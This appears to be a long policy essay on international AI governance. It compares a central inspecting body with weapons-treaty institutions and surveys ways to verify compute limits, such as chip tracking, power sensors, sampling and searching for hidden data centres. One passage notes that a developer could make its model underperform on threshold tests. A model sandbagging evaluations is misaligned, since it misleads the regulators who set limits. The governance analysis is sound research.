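The case for a single body is strongest where someone has to compare confidential information. If two companies in different countries each trained half of a model, each government might see only a run below the threshold, but an office that received records from both could tell that the whole run exceeded it. A single body also needs only one team of scarce specialists and is easier to hold to account. A network of national offices could exchange the same reports, but 20 offices would need 190 pairwise confidentiality agreements, compared with 20 if each dealt with a central office.

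Cameron Kerry and co-authors, writing for Brookings in 2025, think it is too early to centralise AI governance. They doubt that any one body could understand the technology or adapt to it quickly enough, and prefer a "network of networks" modelled on the internet, which has no central governing authority. Governments that find one forum blocked can work through another, just as data takes a different route across the internet when one fails. Some forums will duplicate each other's work, which Kerry and co-authors welcome as a set of natural experiments.

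The internet comparison suits some tasks better than others. Almost everyone follows the internet's protocols without inspection, because a computer that ignores them cannot connect. Limits on training differ because a developer that ignores them gains an advantage over those that respect them, as in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, and adding another forum does not remove that advantage. Kerry and co-authors acknowledge that engineers had to add security and privacy protections to the internet later.

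Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, whose Carnegie Endowment paper predicts a regime complex, see several advantages in having many institutions. Separate bodies can work on science, military uses and access to AI at the same time, each with the members its task requires. Governments can also begin with informal arrangements while a treaty is out of reach. But without a central authority, tasks overlap or go undone, and a dissatisfied country can turn to a more sympathetic forum or set up a rival one. Klein and Patrick cite cyberspace as a warning of how serious these problems can become when the major powers disagree.

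These writers disagree less than they seem to, because they have different functions in mind. Those who favour a network are mostly concerned with sharing knowledge and setting standards, while those who favour a central body are mostly concerned with controlling dangerous training. A regime complex can also include strong organisations. Klein and Patrick's climate example includes the Montreal Protocol, which has one set of binding rules and its own secretariat. Similarly, a single body could inspect frontier training while other organisations handled scientific advice, standards and aid.

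### Two weapons conventions

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 show how much an organisation adds to a rule. Each bans a whole class of weapons, and nearly every state has joined both. Only the chemical treaty created a body to check whether its members comply, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) makes no provision for institutional support, according to UN Geneva's *New Unit Created to Combat Biological Weapons* (2007). Its members did not set up an Implementation Support Unit until 2006. The unit had three staff, and in 2022 members provided for one more, as UNIDIR's *What's Next?* reports. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) names five officials and an intern as the meeting's secretariat. The treaty's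 annual budget is just over $2.1 million, according to *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2024) by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). The unit organises meetings and helps members with paperwork, but it cannot inspect anything. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council. Russia did so in 2022 over laboratories in Ukraine, and UNODA records that the Council did not adopt Russia's draft resolution.

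The OPCW has about 500 staff. Its approved budget for 2026 is €82.9 million, including €33.2 million for verification, and provides for 210 inspections of industrial sites (OPCW, 2025). Members must declare relevant facilities and let inspectors in. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory. The IAEA, included in the table for scale, is several times larger. However, its staff also work on nuclear safety, medicine and farming, and inspections take up well under half of its regular budget.

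| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention (OPCW) | IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 187 | 193 | About 180 |
| Staff | About 5 | About 500 | About 2,500 |
| Annual budget | $2.1 million | €82.9 million (2026) | Over €400 million, before voluntary contributions |
| Routine inspections | None | 210 at industrial sites in 2026 | Nuclear sites and material in most countries |
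| Smaller governing body | None | Executive Council of 41 states | Board of Governors of 35 states |
| Decisions | Consensus | Two-thirds vote on substance if consensus fails | Mostly simple majority; two thirds for the budget |

These figures do not prove that inspectors make a ban work. CBW Events, which reports on the biological weapons meetings, points out that biological weapons did not become widespread in the past half-century, despite the treaty's weak institutions. Syria, however, used chemical weapons after it joined the chemical treaty in 2013. Its former government had declared 26 sites, and a UN official told the Security Council in March 2026 that more than a hundred others may have been involved, according to Rev's transcript, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026). The Soviet Union broke the biological treaty too, running a vast secret weapons programme for years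 after ratifying it.

The chemical weapons treaty may have inspectors, and the biological treaty none, partly because chemical weapons are easier to inspect. Chemical stocks and factories are bulky, whereas someone can grow a dangerous pathogen from a tiny sample in an ordinary laboratory. The timing also favoured chemical inspections, because governments finished that treaty just after the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow both wanted to destroy old stocks. Negotiators later tried to add inspections to the biological treaty, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheating and expose commercial secrets.

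The comparison is more reliable on particular tasks than on overall success. By 2023, OPCW inspectors had verified the destruction of every chemical weapons stockpile that members had declared. The biological treaty had no inspectors to do similar work. AI has something in common with both. A data centre able to train a frontier model is as conspicuous as a chemical factory and can use as much electricity as a city, but copied model weights are as easy to hide as a pathogen.

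### Members and votes

Under the biological treaty's consensus rule, any member can block a decision. CBW Events reports that Russian objections to how observers may take part have reduced the annual meetings since 2022 to formalities. In December 2025 the members could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure, and closed a meeting scheduled for three days on the first day. According to the Arms Control Association's *BWC Review Conference Dispatch*, some proposals at the 2022 review conference had support from many countries in several regions and were in the draft a day before the end, but were missing from the final text. Members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe have also blocked decisions, with Russia, Armenia and Azerbaijan each vetoing its budget in the past, according to The Organization for World Peace's *OSCE Resolves Long-Standing Fiscal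 Deadlock In A New 2026 Budget*.

Consensus gets harder as a group grows. Suppose each member independently has a 1% chance of objecting to a proposal. Ten members will all agree about 90% of the time (0.99^10), but 187 will all agree only about 15% of the time (0.99^187). In practice, allies object together and diplomats trade concessions, so these numbers only illustrate the trend.

The OPCW tries for consensus but can vote when that fails. In 2021 it passed its budget by 102 votes to 12, with 18 abstentions, according to The Trench's *OPCW*. Under a consensus rule, any one of the 12 could have blocked it. But a state that keeps losing votes may stop cooperating, and a powerful state may refuse to join a body in which others can outvote it.

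Designers can also decide what happens when members are deadlocked. An OPCW challenge inspection, for example, goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council (31 of 41 states) vote within 12 hours to stop it, so the accused state needs broad support to block it. But this rule is of little use if no member will request an inspection, and none ever has, although the OPCW (2025) assigns inspectorate staff to plan and train for such missions. Governments may fear a retaliatory request, or an inspection that finds nothing.

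Members of the biological treaty are negotiating a stronger institution, including new bodies for scientific advice and for assistance. CBW Events reports that negotiators agreed in February to expand the support unit's role but left the number of new staff blank. According to its *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), 93.5% of the draft was agreed or close to it in August. The last week of talks is due to begin on 7 December 2026, and the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference has warned that the process could implode without a deal.

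Strict powers tend to keep members away. In the 1990s Canada, Norway and other committed governments moved the campaign against landmines out of a forum that worked by consensus, and finished the Ottawa Treaty in 1997. More than 160 states joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not, and five countries that border Russia have since decided to leave, citing the threat from it. An AI treaty without the main developers' governments would face the same pressure, because its members would be holding back while their rivals did not.

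For limits on frontier training, including the United States and China matters more than having many members. But other countries would reasonably ask why they should accept decisions made by the two governments with the most to gain. Michael Veale and colleagues, whom Maas and Villalobos cite, complain of a "paradox of participation", in which Global South countries take part but lack the resources to do so meaningfully.

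The IAEA's board is a partial answer. The outgoing board gives 13 of the 35 seats to the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, chosen by region, and the full membership elects the other 22. An AI council could likewise reserve seats for the countries with the most computing power and let the other countries elect a majority of the council. But the United States and China might accept this only if each could veto inspections of its own companies, and the organisation would then lose the power it most needed.

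### Money

Most of the OPCW's income comes from compulsory contributions, which members pay roughly according to their wealth. When it set its latest budget, 32 members were in arrears. Money that arrives late in the year often goes unspent until a later year, and the reserve fund's target of €8–9 million would cover only five or six weeks of spending. The biological treaty has come closer to running out of money. In March 2017, its support unit could fund staff contracts only until the end of April, according to Arms Control Law's *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament* (2017).

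Members can also weaken an inspectorate by letting inflation shrink its budget, without voting against it. The OPCW's director-general said in 2021 that after a decade of this, the organisation's programme was impossible to maintain. For 2026, members approved 210 industrial inspections, down from the usual 241. India argued in its statement to the OPCW, *Agenda 10(e): Administrative and Financial Matters*, that all 241 could be funded within the same spending limit.

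An AI body that used the UN's scale of contributions would get about 42% of its income from the United States and China, the two governments whose companies it would mostly inspect. Either could severely disrupt its work by paying late. Housing it inside the UN would save some money, but the UN's finances are poor, and IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts* reports a cut of almost 19% in staff posts.

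A levy on developers would leave the organisation less exposed to pressure from governments. Rumman Chowdhury has proposed a body that all companies building or using generative AI would fund, with no conditions attached. The Chemical Weapons Convention applies a similar principle to states, requiring members that have chemical weapons to reimburse the OPCW for verifying their destruction. A treaty could set the levy in proportion to the compute each company uses. If companies chose how much to give, they could threaten to give less after an unwelcome inspection.

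### Hiring experts without being captured

In early 2026 the OPCW advertised an inspector's job, *Inspector (P-3)*, at an estimated $8,727 a month, or about $105,000 a year, usually free of income tax. Leading AI companies have advertised research jobs with base salaries above $300,000, not counting shares. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has offered up to about £145,000 for technical posts, which is high for the civil service but well below the AI companies' salaries.

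An inspectorate could afford to pay market rates. Employing 100 specialists at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year. That is more than half of the OPCW's budget but a tiny fraction of what a frontier developer spends on computing. The harder obstacle is political, because international organisations have common pay scales and governments dislike paying an inspector more than a minister. Some engineers would accept less money for public work, particularly for a few years, but an organisation that relies on this should expect high turnover.

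Companies could lend their own engineers, who know the systems best, but they might be reluctant to embarrass an employer they expected to return to. In a similar case, the US aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. After two crashes killed 346 people, a congressional investigation found conflicts of interest and weak oversight.

An inspectorate can be captured even if no staff move between it and the companies it inspects. If it depends on those companies for its data, tests and understanding of the technology, it will probably come to see the risks much as they do. Licensing can also favour incumbents. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argues that central control over frontier AI would mainly benefit the companies already in the lead. OpenAI's founders were among the first to propose an IAEA-like body. That is a reason for caution,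 although a company can sincerely want a rule that also benefits it.

The organisation could bar staff from inspecting a former employer, make them sell their shares in AI companies, and buy enough computing power to run its own tests. These precautions would help, but each costs money or shrinks the pool of applicants. The OPCW generally limits staff to seven years, which leaves less time for cosy relationships to form but also forces out experienced inspectors.

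### Access and changes to the rules

OPCW inspectors routinely visit declared sites, but they depend on governments to direct them to suspected violations. In the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025), the OPCW's head told members that the Secretariat "cannot initiate any investigation". When Ukraine asked that year for an inquiry into alleged Russian use of chemical weapons, CBW Magazine (2025) reported that the inquiry might need the support of a majority of members.

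Accusing a major power is politically risky, so an AI inspectorate would need inspection rights that do not depend on an accusation. The treaty would have to specify which data centres it covers, how much notice inspectors must give and which records they may see and copy. It should also let the secretariat open an inquiry itself when records are inconsistent. Each member would have to pass a law requiring companies to give inspectors access.

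The organisation also needs a quick way to change technical rules. After attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, OPCW members used the treaty's fast procedure for technical changes, which does not require every country to ratify. They agreed in November 2019 to add this family of chemicals to the treaty's most tightly controlled list, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack.

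That would be slow for AI. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, which is close to published estimates for language models. After 27 months, a run of roughly 8 × 10^24 operations would achieve what once took 10^26, and a threshold set at 10^26 would be about twelve times too high.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) recommends that an expert panel regularly revise compute thresholds. The paper notes that the European Commission can already change the threshold in the EU's AI Act without new legislation, although the European Parliament and member governments can object. The panel would adjust the threshold when a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than earlier models had needed. This gives the panel a rule to follow, but somebody has to choose the performance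 tests, and a developer that wanted a higher threshold could make its model underperform on them.

Governments are unlikely to let experts redefine what they have agreed to restrict. But they might let the panel move the threshold within a range fixed by the treaty. Each change would take effect unless a large majority of the council voted against it within, say, 60 days.

### Whether to copy the IAEA

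The IAEA is an attractive model because it shows that states will let foreign inspectors into some of their most sensitive sites. Proposals borrow different parts of it. OpenAI's founders wanted an authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment, while the legal scholar Simon Chesterman would copy the board, whose members oversee the agency throughout the year.

Maas and Villalobos record several practical objections. Bill Drexel and Michael Depp doubt that governments could ever negotiate such intrusive oversight. Others point to how long the IAEA took to acquire its powers. States founded it in 1957 and adopted its first inspection rules in 1961. It did not take on its leading role against the spread of nuclear weapons until the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and states strengthened its verification powers again in 1997. But a new body can copy a finished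 design, which weakens this objection. The OPCW began inspecting in 1997, four years after its treaty opened for signature.

Another critic, Ian Stewart, argues that inspectors cannot account for AI systems as they do for nuclear material. Stewart would rather copy the IAEA's advisory missions, in which outside experts assess a country's nuclear security. These missions could help a government that lacks capacity, but would do little about one that is cheating.

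The fullest criticism of the nuclear analogy comes from Su and Jia (2025), two scholars at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (roughly, "Getting past the trap of the nuclear analogy"). They think the analogy rests on two mistakes. One is to reason from the fact that both technologies are disruptive, which means only that each stands out from the other technologies of its time, not that they resemble each other. Nuclear technology came from secret laboratories and has a few well-defined uses, while AI developed largely through open research and becomes valuable by spreading into uses that nobody can list in advance. Nuclear regulators know what the danger is, though not where it is, but Su and Jia argue that neither regulators nor developers of AI can say beforehand what the danger will be. They call this "common ignorance".

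The other mistake is to treat the rivalry between the United States and China as a second Cold War. The American and Chinese economies are much more closely connected than the American and Soviet economies were, and other countries and companies now matter more. Su and Jia worry that Cold War language will itself encourage an arms race, and accuse American hawks of using it to win support for tougher policies towards China. They also note that shocks such as the Cuban missile crisis did much to bring about nuclear controls, and that there had been no comparable shock involving AI when they wrote.

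Su and Jia are persuasive about the everyday use of AI and about open models, which inspectors could not count the way they count drums of uranium. They are less convincing about frontier training, because they describe the barriers to developing AI as relatively low, which is not true of the largest training runs. They also recommend controlling the components through which the technology spreads rather than its final form. Advanced chips are one such component, so an inspectorate that tracked large clusters of them would fit this advice quite well, even though Su and Jia are sceptical of American export controls.

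Common ignorance is a more serious problem for an IAEA-style body. An inspector who counts computing operations can show that a developer exceeded a limit, but not that a model trained within the limit is safe. Such a body would therefore need some link to the people who test what models can do, and the limit would need a margin for dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

Su and Jia's warning about latecomers also affects how a treaty should define its members' duties. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states and forbids its other members to acquire nuclear weapons. If governments expect an AI treaty to freeze today's list of frontier developers in the same way, the ambitious ones have a reason to start large training runs before it is signed. It would be safer to base duties on the size of a training run, wherever it takes place, and to specify in advance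 how a newcomer can earn a reserved seat on the council.

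## Detecting violations

A duty based on the size of a training run works only if someone outside the company can find out how large the run was. Many promises about AI give an outsider nothing to measure. In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions, but according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this. A foreign observer who sees a missile launch can't tell whether an officer considered the decision for ten minutes or accepted a computer's recommendation without thinking.

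Arms control has the same weakness. AMC Insights (2026), a series from Uppsala University, reports that nearly 40% of arms control agreements provide for no oversight. Governments reached 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, but such verification has declined since.

### What an outsider could observe

Outsiders can check compliance with a rule only if breaking it changes something they can observe. For AI, the main things they might observe are chips, data centres, training runs, model tests and people.

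Inspectors can count chips. Data centres have unusual power and cooling needs, but inspectors can learn little from outside about what the computers are doing. A training run produces logs, saved copies of the unfinished model, network traffic and a pattern of electricity use. Model tests show what a system can do, provided the tested model is the one the company uses. The people who build these systems also know things that instruments don't record.

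Different rules need different evidence. To check the duty to report runs above 10^26 operations, inspectors mostly need information about chips and runs. For a rule that developers must test models for help with biological weapons, they need information about the tests. A ban on certain kinds of research would be much harder to check, since a few people can do research with little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms that might help, ranked only by an informal judgement of their costs and benefits.

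Methods also differ in how much cooperation they need. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten of them on this basis. Satellites and spies need little or none, inspections need the suspected country's approval, and some methods work only if governments first set rules for the chips. Nearly all proposals begin with developers and governments declaring what they have. The United Nations' brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) cautions that such self-reporting does not replace outside checks.

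### Following the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), from MIRI, is one of the first detailed surveys of how the United States and China might check each other's compliance. It covers how to locate AI chips, how to show that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and how to confirm that test results are genuine. Scher and Thiergart assume that a cheating government might spend billions of dollars to avoid detection.

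The governance mechanism would track chips from the factory onwards and rely less on searching for secret data centres. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, most without AI chips, while fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. Tracking chips also helps when a developer spreads one training run over several buildings.

The simplest way to detect violations needs no new technology. Each country declares where its chips are, inspectors count a random sample, and cameras watch for chips leaving the building. The main obstacle is political, because governments would have to let foreign inspectors into their data centres. Another is that millions of chips are already in use and nobody has tracked them centrally.

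A less intrusive method would have each chip report its location. A server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. A government might prefer this to an inspection because it could reveal only the chip's general area. But each chip signs its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could have another computer answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that sufficiently secure chips were at least two years away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which sorts 20 mechanisms by readiness, still places on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of training in the research stage, and lists inspections and power monitoring as usable now.

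A verifier who knows where the chips are still needs to find out what they are computing. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data centre keep a record of all its work and that a verifier rerun parts of that work to see whether the results match. The rerun would expose the developer's code and model unless it took place in a data centre that both sides trusted, and no such data centre exists yet. Another option is to limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast internal links but a slow link to the outside, fast enough to send text answers to users but too slow for the group to join efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code.

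A verifier testing a model has to know that the developer has not substituted a safer one. Some Nvidia chips can already run a test program in a sealed area that neither the developer nor the verifier can look into, and can certify which model was tested, though they may not withstand an attack by a government. Even a genuine result is only as informative as the test, and the science of testing models is still at an early stage.

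### Inspection intervals and the length of a run

How often inspectors need to visit depends on how quickly a developer could finish a prohibited run. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about what an H100 achieves in practice. Together they do 4 × 10^18 operations a second, so a run of 10^26 operations would take 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days. With 100,000 chips, the same run would take about 29 days.

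| Chips | Time for 10^26 operations | Time for 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 290 days |
| 10,000 | 290 days | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 2.9 days |

Suppose inspectors visit every 90 days and can see only what the chips are doing that day. They would visit the smaller data centre at least three times during the run. The larger one could start the day after a visit, finish within a month and be back to ordinary work two months before the inspectors return. A data centre with about 32,000 chips would need 90 days for the run, so one with more chips could complete it between visits.

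If better algorithms reduce the compute needed tenfold, a run of 10^25 operations will produce a model that used to take 10^26. The 10,000-chip data centre will then also be able to finish the run between visits, and the minimum number of chips needed to do so will fall to about 3,200.

Surprise visits are of limited help because they can easily miss a run. If they come at random, once every 90 days on average, the chance that at least one falls within a 29-day run is about 27%, and within a 2.9-day run about 3%.

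A better solution is equipment that keeps recording between visits, so that inspectors can find even a short training run in the records. They might still learn of it two months after the developer finished the model, which would be too late if the model gave its owner a lasting advantage. For the largest data centres, somebody would have to read the records every few days.

### Six layers of verification

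In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) identify four things a verifier would have to establish to be confident that a country was complying: developers have described their declared work accurately, that work follows the rules, known data centres are not doing undeclared work, and there are no hidden data centres. A cheat will exploit whichever of these the verifier checks least well, so excellent monitoring of known sites achieves little if nobody is looking for hidden ones.

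They then propose six kinds of evidence, or layers, each of which could in principle cover all four points. The layers are largely independent, so a government that defeated one might still be caught by another.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip signs a record of the code and data it used | Limited versions on sale, probably not secure against a government | Code, data and the model itself |
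| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware | The sampled data, and more if a tap contains a hidden spying function |
| Power and other sensors | The verifier compares readings with the declared work | Analysis methods unfinished | Little from the readings, much more from rerunning the work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Could start soon | Whatever a employee discloses beyond the violation |
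| Interviews | Verifiers question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon | Accidental disclosures |
| National intelligence | Governments use their own spies and interception | In use | Anything the agency can obtain |

The chip features would give the most exact evidence, but they are hard to trust. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities during 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this kind of technology. Makers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after selling the chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

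Separate sensors avoid some of this because a verifier can fit them to existing chips and choose a simple design, but they are less precise. Over 90 days, 100,000 chips can perform about 3 × 10^26 operations. If the sensors leave 10% of that unexplained, the gap of 3 × 10^25 is too small to hide a run of 10^26 operations but large enough to hide three runs of 10^25. The same margin of error may therefore be acceptable this year but too wide in a few years, if verifiers need to detect smaller runs by then.

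Researchers have started to test the idea on real hardware. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measures the electric current drawn by an Nvidia H200 chip to check what the chip is doing. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines how much computation a cheat could hide from a power meter. However, a cheat can perform more operations with the same electricity by using a less precise number format, and a power meter cannot detect the change. The verifier can narrow the uncertainty by rerunning declared work on its own machines and by making assumptions about what the cheat is trying to do, but the paper acknowledges that part of this scheme is not yet possible for any verifier.

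*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a data centre. The developer keeps the data, and the verifier keeps only a hash of it, a short code that would change if anyone altered the data. If the verifier later asks about a particular day, the developer has to show that its declared work fits the stored hashes. This protects secrets well, but it doesn't detect chips in a building the verifier doesn't know about, a problem the paper leaves out of scope.

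The detection layers that rely on people are the closest to ready, and they could also expose attempts to defeat the technical layers. Large projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. A government could still confine a secret project to a small, closely watched group, and fewer people will need to know about such a project as AI takes over more of the engineering. Whistleblowers also need protection from their own government, which might be breaking the agreement itself.

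### Inspection without giving away secrets

The information that would prove compliance is often what a developer most wants to keep secret. An inspector who could see that a training run had used 9 × 10^25 operations might also see how the company had trained such a good model with so little compute. Governments also worry that inspectors will learn about military projects or find ways to sabotage a data centre.

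In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) call this the transparency-security tradeoff and treat it as the central political problem for some agreements. They judge that governments could not reliably verify rules on data-centre computation today but probably could after five years of serious work. They expect verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even then, because a country will not let a rival examine the software in its drones.

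One proposal combines simple verification devices in ordinary data centres with one special data centre that both sides have checked. Baker and colleagues describe how a small version of this special data centre might work. The verifier supplies and guards the computers, so it knows nobody has rigged the tests. The developer controls the building's outer perimeter and everything that leaves, so it knows nobody is stealing its model. The model and the test questions go in, and only a short answer comes out, perhaps just "compliant" or "not compliant".

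Such a short answer is hard to question. A government told that its company had failed would want to know why, and a useful explanation would reveal more information. Baker and colleagues suggest using human auditors who see limited intermediate results, or AI auditors whose memory the two sides could erase afterwards. They are unsure when AI auditors would be reliable enough.

Britain's AI Security Institute has used the sealed computing feature in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software. But the participants wanted the pilot to succeed. An American device in a Chinese data centre would need much closer scrutiny. The two sides could agree on a simple published design, take apart a random sample of the devices, and keep them off the internet.

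Developing verification tools jointly might make violations easier to detect. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper with Chinese and Western authors, favours research on verification that both countries can trust. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Amodo builds verification tools and would benefit from such a programme, but the precedent is a good one because each government learned what the other's instruments could detect before it had to rely on them.

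### Sampling declared sites

An inspectorate with a limited budget can't visit every data centre. Suppose a country has declared 100 sites, five of which are breaking the rules, and inspectors choose 20 at random. The chance that they miss all five is

(80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.32,

so they find at least one about 68% of the time. To raise that to 95% they would have to visit 45 sites. Alternatively, they could draw a fresh sample of 20 each quarter, which gives a 99% chance over a year if the violations continue.

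These figures assume that an inspector always recognises a violation. If inspectors recognise only half of the violations at the sites they visit, the 68% falls to about 41%. If just one site is breaking the rules, a sample of 20 includes it only 20% of the time. Sampling is therefore a good deterrent against widespread cheating but a poor one against a single important violation, which is more likely in frontier training. Inspectors should visit the largest data centres every time and sample the rest.

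A site that the country has not declared has no chance of being in the sample.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Inspectors who check only declared nuclear material can miss a secret weapons programme, as happened in Iraq. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and declared its research reactors and their fuel to the IAEA. Inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, the main nuclear site, and found the declared material in place. But Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, at other sites and in Tuwaitha buildings that the inspectors did not enter. The IAEA discovered the size of the programme only after the Gulf War in 1991, when the UN Security Council gave its inspectors far wider access.

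The inspectors' routine work was to confirm that a country had not diverted declared material, but for most of the 1980s Iraq was building a separate programme. The IAEA could ask for a special inspection at other sites, but it did not use that power in Iraq, and it had little information about where to look.

The IAEA's board responded in 1997 with a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. A country that accepts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice but sometimes with two hours', and take samples from surfaces and soil to look for traces of undeclared work. The country can ask for "managed access", which lets it, for example, cover equipment that would reveal a commercial secret. More than 140 states have brought the protocol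 into force, but it is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

An AI agreement could copy the wider declarations used in nuclear safeguards. Governments would report chip production, large purchases of memory and cooling equipment, and new power connections, and inspectors could check these reports for inconsistencies. The sampling used in nuclear inspections has no close equivalent for AI. Enriched uranium leaves particles that a laboratory can identify years later, but a chip that trained a prohibited model looks like any other, and its owner can delete the logs.

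An AI inspectorate should not expect to find every violation itself. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. That makes inspectors dependent on governments that have their own interests and may be unwilling to accuse an ally. A proposal in AMC Insights (2026) would avoid this dependence with a global network that gathers electricity, chip-export and cloud-computing data and automatically triggers an inspection when the data look suspicious. False alarms would be a problem, because aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency mines, like AI data centres, draw a large, steady supply of power. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines.

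### The enforcement breaking point

In *How to Catch a GPU*, written for the Dutch group Existential Risk Observatory, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) try to work out how small a hidden data centre must be before nobody can find it. They divide the verifier's task into keeping monitored chips from being used to break the rules, making sure that new chips go only to monitored sites, and finding existing chips that someone has hidden. For each measure, they look for an "enforcement breaking point", the compute threshold at which it stops working.

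Koopmanschap and Barten expect the first two tasks to remain manageable as thresholds fall. Inspectors can watch each known chip however small the prohibited run is, and so few factories make advanced chips that tracking new chips is realistic. As a last resort, governments could cut the power to a data centre or halt chip production. No government has agreed to either measure, so including them makes the two tasks look easier than they are. Koopmanschap and Barten leave such political and legal barriers out of their analysis.

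Hidden chips are much harder to find at smaller sites. The table combines the paper's account of how visible a site would be with the running times calculated above.

| Chips (H100 or equivalent) | Power | How visible it is | Time for 10^26 operations | Time for 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Difficult to conceal | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Large cooling plant, mostly detectable unless deliberately hidden | 290 days | 2.9 days |
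| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel | 7.9 years | 29 days |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container | 79 years | 290 days |

How easily a hidden site could violate the treaty depends on where the treaty sets its limit. A site small enough to escape notice would need years to exceed a limit of 10^26, but could exceed 10^24 in a month. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a ban above 10^24 and monitoring of groups of chips equivalent to as few as 16 H100s. Al Ramiah and colleagues would set the limit at 10^25, and two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examine set it at 10^27. A lower limit gives more protection against future algorithms but is much harder to enforce.

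The evidence for the 10,000-chip figure is thin, as it comes from a single study in which a program classified satellite images. The program found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a government that disguised its buildings could hide a larger site than the study suggests. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

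Sales records provide another check. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China without naming the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder but would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for. If a tenth of those were in one place, they could complete a run of 10^26 operations in a month.

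### The sceptics' case

The most serious technical objection is that algorithms keep improving. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year, as assumed earlier for threshold updates, it falls by a factor of 81 in four years. A hidden site with 1,000 chips would need almost eight years to complete a 10^26 run today, but four years from now it could get the same result in about five weeks.

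Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could keep an ability out of reach indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the frontier so that governments can understand new dangers and prepare defences before the ability spreads. Whether this is enough depends on the danger. A small site that is four years behind hardly matters if governments mainly fear that a rival will get ahead. But if they fear a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, four years is only a delay that they need to use to prepare.

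Undeclared chips are a second problem, because even a good system for tracking new chips does not locate the old ones. They should matter less over time if production keeps growing and newer chips are faster, because they will make up a shrinking share of the world's computing power. But this will help little in the first few years of an agreement, when the parties trust each other least. Having parties declare their existing chips when they join and rewarding whistleblowers would help, but some uncertainty would remain.

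Sceptics also point out that software leaves few traces. A research team can develop a better training method on a few chips, and a thief can copy a finished model in hours. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over many small sites. Harack and colleagues assume that such distributed training will work well and that algorithms will improve quickly, but they still think that governments could verify rules on data centres if inspectors covered small sites as well as large ones. The proposals for detecting stolen models and small-scale research are much weaker, and rely mostly on whistleblowers and intelligence.

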